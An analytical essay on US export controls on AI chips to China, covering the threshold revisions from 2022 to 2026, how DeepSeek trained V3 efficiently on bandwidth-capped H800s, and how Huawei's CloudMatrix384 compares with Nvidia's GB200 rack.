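In December 2024 the government added a limit on memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the rule as covering HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package. By their reading, exporters can generally still ship HBM2, a standard about eight years old, but not HBM2e or anything newer.

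This test covers memory sold separately, which a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei would need to complete its own chips, but not HBM already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM, while a memory maker would need a licence to sell similar stacks to Huawei.

The rule also came too late to stop Huawei from stockpiling. In its 2023 rule, BIS had warned about this kind of delay while responding to some companies' complaints that the 2022 controls took effect too quickly. It said six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

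In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. By Nvidia's account, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not limited either of these. Nvidia didn't have to design a new chip to avoid this limit, because within months the Trump administration agreed to let H20 sales resume.

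### January 2026: a higher ceiling with conditions

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. BIS put the policy into effect the next month. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, said that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

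Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still presume denial for other controlled chips. A chip that reaches either limit doesn't qualify for case-by-case review, which avoids the logical fault of the 2022 rule. The revision also adds memory bandwidth to the test for complete AI chips.

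The limits are generous. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The thresholds are just above the AMD chip's figures, much as the 2022 thresholds were at or just below the A100's. The H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20, and it is also better at inference, the capability that made the H20 worrying.

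Several conditions make it harder to design a chip to fit the rule. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which was on 13 January 2026 according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), so Nvidia can't develop a new product just below the thresholds, as it did with the H20. The sale condition also excludes the B30A, which would probably have exceeded the TPP limit as well. Exporters have to explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Exporters must also report link speed and memory capacity, but the rule doesn't limit either.

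Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send half a million to China, with as much arithmetic power as 3.3 million H20s. The cap is loose, but the earlier thresholds did not limit the number of compliant chips at all. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. The buyer must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, and the exporter must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China or several other countries.

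A tariff adds a further restraint. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a new 25% tariff on imports of certain chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, a range that includes the H200. How many H200s reach China also depends on how many licences officials grant and whether Chinese companies want the chips at the higher price.

### The performance gap under each rule

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare Nvidia's B300, the chip with the highest TPP in their data, with the best Nvidia chip that each set of rules allowed China to buy. Under the 2022 rule the gap is 3.54-fold. Under the thresholds that followed it is 23.6-fold, and with H200 sales it falls back to 3.54-fold. (They take the later thresholds from a January 2025 rule that Commerce has since said it will rescind, but the TPP and density figures date from 2023.)

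The first and last gaps are the same because the H800 and H200 have the same computing power as the H100. The January 2026 policy therefore returned China to the computing power per chip that the 2022 rule would have allowed, with faster links and memory than the H800 had.

The gap of 23.6 needs care, because the B300 didn't exist when Nvidia designed the H20. It combines two changes:

$$23.6 \approx 6.7 \times 3.54$$

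The first factor is the H100's advantage over the H20, which the 2023 rule created. The second is Nvidia's progress since the H100, which would have widened the gap under any fixed threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years. If that continues and the H200 remains the best chip available to China, the gap would grow to about sevenfold within a year and a half. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so a fixed limit on it would tighten much more slowly.

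TPP also exaggerates the gap for some work, because the rules use whichever number length gives a chip its highest score. The B300 scores highest at 4 bits, but developers have more commonly used 16 bits for training, and at that length it is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H200.

The gaps are smaller still per dollar. A B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as an H20, but only 2.57 times as much as an H200. A buyer limited to the H20 was therefore much worse off per chip than per dollar. This supports the IFP's argument that a rule should take into account cost as well as the power of a single chip, although chip prices don't include the extra servers and networking that a larger cluster needs.

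Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They compare the controls to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting a permanent lead, but it is a weaker argument against people such as Allen, who expect the controls to gain only a year or two.

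### Whether each revision closed a gap or moved it

For training, the better-chosen limit in the 2023 revision held, in the sense that it closed most of the gap. A Chinese company that had been able to buy an H800 now needed nearly seven H20s to do the same arithmetic. Nvidia found no compliant design that avoided this loss, and the H20's faster memory and links can't make up for it when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

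That supports Allen's view of 2022, with one reservation. If the first rule had used the 4,800 threshold without the link test, Nvidia couldn't have sold the A800 or H800, but it could have sold a chip just below the threshold, with about 30% of the H100's arithmetic speed and all of its link speed and memory. Buyers would have needed a little more than three such chips to replace one H100. They would have paid more for servers and networking, but the IFP's estimate for the B30A suggests that this extra cost can be modest if the price of the chips reflects their lower performance. A simple arithmetic limit would therefore have been much stronger than the first rule, though still much weaker than the one that followed.

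The 2023 revision did little to limit inference. Memory bandwidth had been unrestricted all along, and the H800 had as much of it as the H100, so the revision didn't push Nvidia's engineers from links to memory. The main change was in how developers used chips, as reasoning models and reinforcement learning made fast memory more valuable after officials had settled on the thresholds. The fault in the 2022 rule was visible in its text, whereas the one in the 2023 rule came from a reasonable guess about AI development that turned out to be wrong. A government can avoid the first kind of mistake by checking which chips its tests would let through, but it can only reduce the second, by measuring more quantities and revising the rule quickly.

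The revisions weren't quick. Nvidia could sell the A800 for about a year, the H800 for about seven months, and the H20 until April 2025, about a year and a half after the 2023 rule. Tightening a rule also doesn't recover chips already sold. The H800s that Chinese companies had bought legally stayed in use, including those on which DeepSeek trained V3. The administration has since loosened the limits, first letting H20 sales resume and then allowing H200 sales. That was a political choice, since nobody had found a technical way around the April 2025 licence requirement.

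## How DeepSeek trained on chips with slowed links, and what it cost

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a leading model trained on H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training system, and Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek later published measurements from the same cluster of 2,048 chips. Together, the two papers allow a fairly good estimate of how much the slowed links reduced training speed, and the reduction seems to have been small. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to limit it, but they were also lucky that the 2022 rule had slowed a link that wasn't their main bottleneck.

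### The links DeepSeek had

In practice, an H800 can use about 160 of its 200 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth inside a node, and about 40 of its 50 gigabytes per second of InfiniBand bandwidth between nodes. An H100 has 450 gigabytes per second inside the node and the same 50 between nodes. The cap therefore reduced NVLink's speed advantage over InfiniBand from ninefold to fourfold, without slowing InfiniBand.

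Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek gave each node eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, to compensate for the slower NVLink. The 2022 rule allowed this because it limited the chip's own connections, not the network cards next to it. This amount of networking was not unusual. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on H100s that also had 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between them. The cards therefore gave DeepSeek the same bandwidth as Meta between nodes, but didn't replace the bandwidth it had lost within each node.

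V3 puts most of its communication load on the network between nodes. Nearly every layer has 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight nodes. Each token goes to eight of these experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Such exchanges are slow even on H100s, whose links are not capped. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that sending out the tokens on H100s with standard software took 1.3 milliseconds among eight chips in one node and 5.8 milliseconds among 16 chips in two nodes. DeepSeek says V3's chips would have needed about as much time for communication as for computing.

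### Keeping each layer in one piece

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the slowed NVLink would have made it inefficient. Developers often use this technique to fit a model into memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and stored the optimiser's running averages in 16 bits instead of 32. The chips also recalculated some intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, because recalculating them took little compute.

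A rough calculation shows what the cap would have cost a lab that did split its layers. Meta split each layer of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, across the eight H100s in a server. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-MoE*, a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, give the traffic for such a split. For each token, every chip sends

$$2h \cdot \frac{n-1}{n}$$

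numbers for the attention part of a layer and the same again for the rest of it, where *n* is the number of chips and *h*, as before, is the length of a token's list of numbers. Llama's lists have 16,384 numbers and the model has 126 layers. At 16 bits, and assuming that the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass, each chip sends about 29 megabytes per token. That takes 64 microseconds over an H100's NVLink and 145 over an H800's. The chip's share of the arithmetic takes about 380 microseconds at 80% of peak speed.

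Meta's method would have run just as fast on H800s if communication overlapped perfectly with computation, and would have taken about 18% longer with no overlap. The cap was therefore a fairly weak restriction, even for a lab that didn't change its training method. The same kind of split would have slowed V3 more, because its layers do less arithmetic for each number sent, which would have made the traffic per operation more than twice as high.

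### Sending each token to at most four nodes

If all eight of a token's experts are in other nodes, sending each one a separate copy over InfiniBand takes eight times as long as sending a single copy. DeepSeek's software instead sends one copy to each node that holds any of those experts, and the chip that receives it passes it over NVLink to the chips in that node that hold them. InfiniBand traffic then depends on the number of nodes the experts are in rather than the number of experts.

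DeepSeek also limited each token to four nodes. V3's router scores every expert for each token, adds up the two best scores in each node, and picks the four nodes with the highest totals. It then chooses the token's eight experts from those nodes only. Sending a token over InfiniBand then takes at most 4*t*.

NVLink is about four times as fast (160 gigabytes per second against 40), so each handover inside a node takes *t*/4, and eight of them take 2*t*. Handovers can start as soon as the first tokens arrive, so the two networks work simultaneously:

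$$T = \max\left(4t,\ 8 \times \frac{t}{4}\right) = 4t$$

The slowed NVLink is idle about half the time. If an H100 could also use 80% of its nominal NVLink speed, it would finish the handovers in 0.9*t*, but the InfiniBand transfers would still take 4*t*. The cap therefore caused no delay in this part of the job, where most of V3's traffic arises.

V3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. A chip sending out 4,096 tokens takes about 2.9 milliseconds to send four copies of each and 5.9 to send eight. The limit on nodes accounts for only part of this saving. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would fall in about 5.3 nodes on average without the limit and 3.6 with it, so the limit cuts traffic by about a third. The rest of the saving comes from sending only one copy to each node.

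Limiting each token to four nodes sometimes keeps it from reaching an expert that would have suited it. A measurement of chip speed won't show this drawback, because it comes from the model's design. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek tested the routing's effect on accuracy in small models before using it in V3. However, the technical report calculates that spare NVLink capacity would have let V3 use up to 13 experts per token without any more InfiniBand traffic.

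### Hiding the messages behind computing

Even with each token limited to four nodes, communication took about as long as computation. If the two had not overlapped at all, each step would have taken about twice as long as the computation alone.

The obstacle to overlap is that a chip can't run its experts before the tokens arrive, and can't start the next layer before the results return. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two unrelated pieces of work at once. One is a portion of the batch on its forward pass, and the other is a different portion on its backward pass. The forward pass through a layer has four parts:

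- The chip computes attention, in which tokens draw on information from one another.
- It sends the tokens to their experts, a step called dispatch.
- The experts process them.
- The results return, a step called combine.

The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse. While the chip computes attention or runs experts for one portion, messages for the other are in transit, and then the two portions swap roles.

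DualPipe also splits the backward pass into two parts. The chip first computes the gradients that the previous pipeline stage needs. It can compute the gradients for its own parameters later, when it would otherwise be idle, because no other stage needs them.

DualPipe gets its name from feeding the batch into the pipeline from both ends. Half of the portions start on the first chip and half on the last, so each chip has to hold two sets of layers, and the cluster holds two copies of the model. For most models that would take too much memory, but V3's experts are spread across so many chips that each chip stores only a few.

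The technical report also gives formulas for how long chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Suppose one portion's forward pass through a stage takes one unit of time and its backward pass takes two, one of them for the chip's own parameters. With 16 stages, a standard schedule then leaves 45 units idle and DualPipe leaves 14. An earlier schedule that also splits the backward pass leaves only 15, so DualPipe's main advantage is that it overlaps communication with computation. In the published measurements, a training step took 19.9 seconds, including about 2.1 seconds when chips were idle in the pipeline.

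### Smaller numbers

DeepSeek shortened the messages by sending tokens to their experts in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It kept 16 bits for the results sent back, because adding up the outputs of several experts needs more precision. A round trip therefore takes three bytes per number instead of four.

The engineers also tried to send less data on the return trip by inventing a format that stores the logarithm of each number. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, its 8-bit version was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version was about as good as 16 bits. But Nvidia's chips have no circuits for converting to and from the format, and doing it in software during the exchange would have added 50 to 100% to the work, so DeepSeek dropped the idea.

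V3 also did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, at which an H800 is in theory twice as fast. Faster computing doesn't compensate for slow links, and if anything makes them a bigger problem, because it leaves less time in which to hide messages. Training in 8 bits was difficult because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code moves the running total into full 32-bit storage after every 128 products, and scales numbers in small groups so that one very large value reduces precision only within its group. In trial runs on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

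### Code for the network

Standard communication software would have wasted much of the InfiniBand bandwidth, so DeepSeek wrote its own and later released it as DeepEP. An H800 does its arithmetic in 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to move data. On these 20, separate groups of threads send tokens over InfiniBand, pass arriving tokens on to NVLink, and receive them at the other end. The software shifts threads between these jobs as traffic changes. Some of the code is in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia's chips that most developers never write by hand. DeepSeek used it to keep the data being moved from filling the cache, a small on-chip memory that the computation also needs.

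DeepSeek laid out the physical network to match the route tokens take, dividing it into eight separate planes. The first chip in every node connects to the first plane, the second chip to the second, and so on. A token crosses to the chip in the same position in another node, and NVLink then carries it within that node. Each plane needs only two layers of switches, while a single network for more than ten thousand chips would normally need three. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this design costs about $4,400 per connected chip, compared with $7,500 for three layers. In tests on the cluster, each chip transferred more than 40 gigabytes per second, close to the network cards' limit.

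### What it cost in training speed

The most visible loss was the processing units that DeepSeek used for communication instead of computing, which Zhao and colleagues put at "up to" 20, or about 15% of the chip. Most of this loss isn't due to the cap, because an uncapped chip also has to move tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that when Nvidia's engineers ran the same model on uncapped H100s with DeepSeek's communication code, they also gave up 20 units, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

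Utilisation gives a broader check, because it includes everything that slows a chip down. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. At six operations per parameter per token, each chip averaged

$$\frac{6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600} \approx 343 \times 10^{12}$$

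operations per second, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion, which is 39%. The two figures agree once the attention arithmetic is included. The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which raises the total from 222 to about 250 billion operations per token. (They also give a figure of 44%, which counts comparisons with later tokens that the chip can skip.)

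Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43% for Llama 3 on H100s. DeepSeek's figure on the weaker H800s is similar, but it overstates how well DeepSeek did relative to Meta, because Meta computed in 16 bits and DeepSeek mostly in 8. Measured against the H800's 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's utilisation was below 20%. On one of Nvidia's newer chips, going from 16 to 8 bits made V3 training 22% faster. If DeepSeek gained about as much, its utilisation in 16 bits would have been about 32%, well below Meta's.

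That shortfall could come from V3's design rather than the slowed links. Llama 3 is a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, so its chips spend their time on a few very large multiplications. V3's many small experts suit the hardware less well. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication, the work chips do best, took about 70% of the time in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and less than half in V3.

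A comparison on the same model avoids these problems:

| Model and chips | Number format | Tokens per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s | mostly 8-bit | 1,540 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s | mostly 8-bit | 1,412 | 37% |
| Llama 3 405B on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | – | 38 to 43% |

DeepSeek trained V3 about 9% faster per chip on H800s than Nvidia's engineers did on H100s more than a year later. That was despite an advantage in Nvidia's test, which forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, so no chip had to wait for a busier one. Differences in software seem to have mattered more than the difference between the chips. Nvidia's software has to work for many models, while DeepSeek built its system around one, and Nvidia's engineers don't claim to have found the best settings. But if the cap on link speed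 had reduced V3's training speed by, say, 30%, the H100s should have been clearly faster.

The training-speed figures leave out the engineers' time. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework from scratch, along with DualPipe and the communication code, and the papers don't say what any of this cost. Much of that work would have been worthwhile on H100s too, but avoiding tensor parallelism, and finding enough memory to train without it, seems specific to the H800.

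### What software could not recover

Answering users is harder to speed up than training. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user over InfiniBand. The limit rises to about 1,200 in Nvidia's rack of 72 chips because the links there are eighteen times as fast.

The H800's capped NVLink did not cause this gap, because H100s, which are from the same generation, would also have had a ceiling of 67 tokens per second. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating answers puts one expert on each of 320 chips, in 40 nodes that exchange tokens directly over InfiniBand. H100s also came in nodes of eight with 400-gigabit cards. The faster figure is for the Blackwell generation, whose NVLink joins nine times as many chips. Buyers in China lost access to that network because the rules block Blackwell chips, and the rules would block them whatever the H800's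 NVLink speed had been.

The true gap is probably smaller, because every message also has a fixed delay, regardless of its size. In tests of tiny messages, Zhao and colleagues measured delays of about 3.3 microseconds over NVLink and up to 3.7 over InfiniBand. The two exchanges in each layer take 121 microseconds over InfiniBand, so two such delays add little. On the fast rack the exchanges take only 6.7 microseconds, and the delays would about double that. If the rack's delays are similar, its advantage falls to a little under tenfold.

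Software can raise both speed ceilings. V3 can predict the token after next and then check that prediction. Because 80 to 90% of these predictions are right, it produces text about 1.8 times as fast. The same method works on the rack of 72, so it doesn't narrow the gap. For ordinary chat, 67 tokens per second is faster than people read, so that ceiling matters mainly for long reasoning and reinforcement learning.

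### Whether other labs could do the same

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips when leading labs were already using tens of thousands, so V3 directly shows only that the methods work at the smaller scale. They probably work on larger clusters too, because the heavy expert traffic stays within groups of 64 chips and doesn't increase as groups are added. The exchange of gradients between copies of the model does grow, but it is easier to overlap with computation. Meta's utilisation fell only from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. Larger clusters break down more often, but that is true of H100 clusters as well.

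DeepSeek designed its network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They presumably mean export controls, most likely the October 2023 ban on the H800. If so, the limit on how many chips DeepSeek could buy hurt it more than the limit on how fast those chips exchanged data, as McGuire and Amodei would expect.

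V3 is also a single model, and DeepSeek designed it around its own cluster, down to the number of nodes a token may visit. A lab training a different design couldn't assume the same result. The Llama calculation suggests that a dense model would have lost at most about a fifth of its speed, and less with good overlap. Designs that need a lot of traffic inside the node would have lost more.

Skilled engineers are the scarcest resource, and ByteDance's experience suggests how much they matter. In one of its mixture-of-experts models, communication took 32% of training time before optimisation. Jin and colleagues then rebuilt the training system and used it to train a model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. Training ran up to 1.88 times as fast as with Nvidia's standard open-source software. A lab with the same chips and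 less able engineers might therefore have trained at little more than half the speed, a bigger loss than the NVLink cap plausibly caused. DeepSeek has since published its communication code and DualPipe, so other labs no longer have to invent them.

### Which of the methods lasted

DeepSeek kept most of these techniques in V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that builds on V3's training framework. It uses an adjusted version of DualPipe and still sends tokens out in 8 bits and back in 16. But DeepSeek removed the limit on how many nodes a token can visit, and reorganised how it splits the model to keep training efficient. This suggests that DeepSeek had adopted the limit because of the network and dropped it once it could.

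V4 also overlaps messages with computation in smaller pieces. A single program handles the experts on a chip in small groups. While the chip computes one group, it fetches tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reports that inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with separate programs, and up to 1.96 times as fast in small-batch work such as reinforcement learning.

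From this work DeepSeek derived a rule for how fast a link needs to be. An expert of width *d* performs 6*hd* operations on each token and exchanges 3*h* bytes for it, so the token's length *h* cancels out:

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d$$

In V4's larger version, the expert width *d* is 3,072, which gives 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of link speed can then hide the messages for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and any extra bandwidth is wasted. By this rule, an H800's slowed NVLink could keep up with about 1,230 trillion operations per second, which is less than the chip's 8-bit peak of nearly 2,000 trillion but about three times the speed at which V3 actually trained. An InfiniBand card could keep up with only about 307 trillion. V3's experts have a width of 2,048 and do a third less arithmetic per byte, so widening the experts is another way for a lab to compensate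 for slow links.

At ByteDance, Jin and colleagues instead keep all expert traffic inside the node and use InfiniBand only for pipeline stages and for synchronising copies of the model. This reduces traffic on the slower network between nodes but relies on NVLink, which is the link that was slowed on the H800. Like DeepSeek, they drop tensor parallelism, because its traffic stays the same however many chips share a layer and can end up taking longer than the computation. They also send data while the chips are computing, and send gradients between nodes in 16 bits instead of 32.

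Labs that can buy any chip they like use some of the same methods. Nvidia now offers DeepEP in its training software, along with a schedule it compares to DualPipe. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that expert traffic for V3 on H100s took 40 to 60% of training time before optimisation, 30 to 40% with DeepEP, and under 5% once the engineers overlapped it with computing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), about an American open-source training system, cites DualPipe and DeepEP, though a citation shows only that its engineers know the code. The leading American companies publish too little about their systems for outsiders to tell what they use.

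These methods are less necessary on newer hardware. On Nvidia's racks of 72 chips, all 64 chips that share V3's experts fit inside one NVLink network. Expert traffic took only about 20% of training time before optimisation, and Nvidia's engineers chose not to overlap it with computing. Each chip processed 4,020 tokens per second, nearly three times as many as an H100, because of faster arithmetic and memory as well as the larger network.

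## Whether faster networks can make up for weaker chips

In place of the Nvidia racks that Chinese companies can't legally buy, Huawei sells systems with weaker chips and a far larger scale-up network. Its first big supernode, CloudMatrix384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gave the same reason for this approach as Ren Zhengfei, that Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes. (Eric Xu is one of the company's rotating chairmen, and the text is a keynote speech.)

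More chips clearly help with work that splits well, but it is less clear how much of their combined speed is lost when the work is split, and how much the extra parts cost.

### How CloudMatrix384 connects its chips

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, describe the system in detail in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Each 910C has two dies in one package, with eight stacks of memory. A node holds eight of these chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, and 48 nodes fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold a second layer of 112 switch chips, each with 48 ports, one for every node. A message between two nodes therefore passes through one switch in the sending node, one in the second layer and one in the receiving node.

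The network is non-blocking, which means all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, because the links leaving a node have as much total capacity as the links inside it. Epoch AI puts the network's speed at 400 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction, less than half of the 900 in Nvidia's rack. But a 910C does only about a third as much arithmetic as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it has about 40% more link speed relative to its arithmetic.

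CloudMatrix384 has three networks. The fast one uses Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol to join all the AI chips and ordinary processors in the supernode. A slower one links the AI chips to other supernodes over Ethernet. The third is a normal data-centre network for storage, management and outside users.

Copper cables can carry such fast signals only as far as a neighbouring cabinet, according to Xu, so a network that spans 16 racks needs optical links. A transceiver at each end of a link converts electrical signals to light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 6,912 transceivers in the system, or 18 per chip.

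Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and his co-authors say that the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Nvidia lacked the technology to connect racks fast enough. The first explanation seems more likely, since Nvidia had a design and chose not to sell it. A company with stronger chips also gains less from a bigger network, so it has less reason to pay for one.

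### Comparing it with Nvidia's rack

The obvious rival to Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the peak 16-bit speed as about 300 quadrillion operations per second for Huawei's system and 180 for Nvidia's. Each of Huawei's 910C chips reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, and each Blackwell chip at 8. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts CloudMatrix384's power draw at around 560 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues put it at 4.1 times that of the NVL72. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's rack draws about 137 kilowatts.

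| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 560 | 137 | 4.1 |
| Energy per operation at peak (picojoules) | 1.9 | 0.76 | 2.5 |

The last row is power divided by operations per second:

$$\frac{560{,}000}{300 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-12} \text{ joules}$$

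Huawei's system therefore has 1.7 times as much peak arithmetic, but uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation (2.3 times, according to Tom's Hardware). It does better on memory bandwidth, where the gap between single chips is smaller.

The comparison dates from April 2025 and does not include Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. Each Rubin chip reads memory at 22 terabytes per second, so a rack of 72 reads about 1,580 terabytes per second in total. The rack exceeds CloudMatrix384's total with less than a fifth as many chips.

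### What the large network does for users

Zuo and colleagues tested CloudMatrix384 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as V3. Each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, with about 4,000 tokens already in each user's cache and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token.

They compared these results with published figures for Nvidia chips, including the H800s on which DeepSeek serves its own users. Their preferred measure is tokens per second divided by the chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic, and on that measure Huawei's system was more efficient in both phases. But memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so dividing by arithmetic favours a chip that has little of it, just as it would favour the H20. Dividing by memory bandwidth gives a smaller lead:

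| | CloudMatrix384 | DeepSeek's H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| Decode, per trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Decode, per GB/s of memory bandwidth | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Huawei's advantage in decode is 38% by the first measure and 10% by the second. Both figures may overstate it, because DeepSeek's numbers come from a service with real users, whose requests vary in length and arrive unevenly, while Huawei ran a controlled test. (DeepSeek's prefill figure leaves out the parts of prompts that it had already processed and stored.) The comparison shows that a 910C can serve a large model about as well as an H800, but the H800 is from the H100's generation, so the result doesn't show that a supernode can match a Blackwell rack.

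The network probably accounts for part of that result. DeepSeek spreads decode over 144 H800s in 18 nodes, and tokens have to cross InfiniBand to reach most of the experts. Huawei's software can place one expert on each of 320 dies and keep all the traffic on the fast network.

Huawei's system also ran with a stricter limit of 15 milliseconds per token, or at least 67 tokens per second for each user, which is the ceiling Zhao and colleagues calculated for H800s over InfiniBand. The two figures don't compare networks alone, because Huawei's software can predict tokens ahead and their calculation ignores this. Under the stricter limit, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second. The number of users a chip serves at once, calculated by multiplying output by the time per token, fell from about 97 to 8.

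### What one protocol saves

NVLink and InfiniBand use different protocols, so data moving from one to the other has to be unpacked and repacked. UnifiedBus is a single protocol for traffic within and between racks. It also lets a chip read or write another chip's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own, without first exchanging messages about where the data is.

Huawei's executives claim large advantages for this design, based on the company's own figures. According to the transcript of the September 2026 press conference in *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Xu said that UnifiedBus reaches up to 800 gigabytes per second between racks, compared with 200 for Nvidia. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design company, HiSilicon, said that going from the scale-up to the scale-out network takes about 150 nanoseconds with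 one protocol and at least microseconds with two.

Xu's bandwidth comparison is fair but incomplete. His figure of 200 for Nvidia agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 100 in each direction, but he leaves out how much more computing power Nvidia fits in a rack. Matching one 72-chip Nvidia rack takes about 230 of Huawei's 910C chips, which fill more than seven of its compute racks, so Huawei needs fast links between racks to do what Nvidia does inside one.

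The saving in delay matters less than the ratio suggests. To produce a token, DeepSeek's V3 makes about 122 exchanges, two in each of 61 layers. If each exchange involves one change of protocol, and the change takes 150 nanoseconds instead of 2 microseconds, the total saving is

$$122 \times (2 - 0.15) \approx 226 \text{ microseconds}$$

This saving is less than 2% of the time needed to generate a token, even if that takes only 15 milliseconds. In training, where a single exchange can take milliseconds, the saving is negligible. The extra bandwidth helps far more.

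The benefit of direct access to remote memory is better documented. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested communication software on CloudMatrix384 in *StrataCL*. Before a chip can read another's memory, software has to register that memory for sharing. They found that registration was about nine times as fast over UnifiedBus as over a conventional cluster network. This helps most when a program keeps allocating new memory, as mixture-of-experts models do when they serve users.

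Their measurements were also less favorable than Huawei's claims about speed. A chip took 0.7 microseconds to reach memory elsewhere in its node and 2.1 to reach memory in another node, and bandwidth was about 12% lower in the second case. Zuo and colleagues had reported a bandwidth loss of under 3% and less than a microsecond of extra delay. The two groups may have measured differently, but the network seems less uniform than Zuo and colleagues suggested. More than half of the later group also work at Huawei, so they had no obvious reason to make the system look worse.

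### Nested BSP in plain terms

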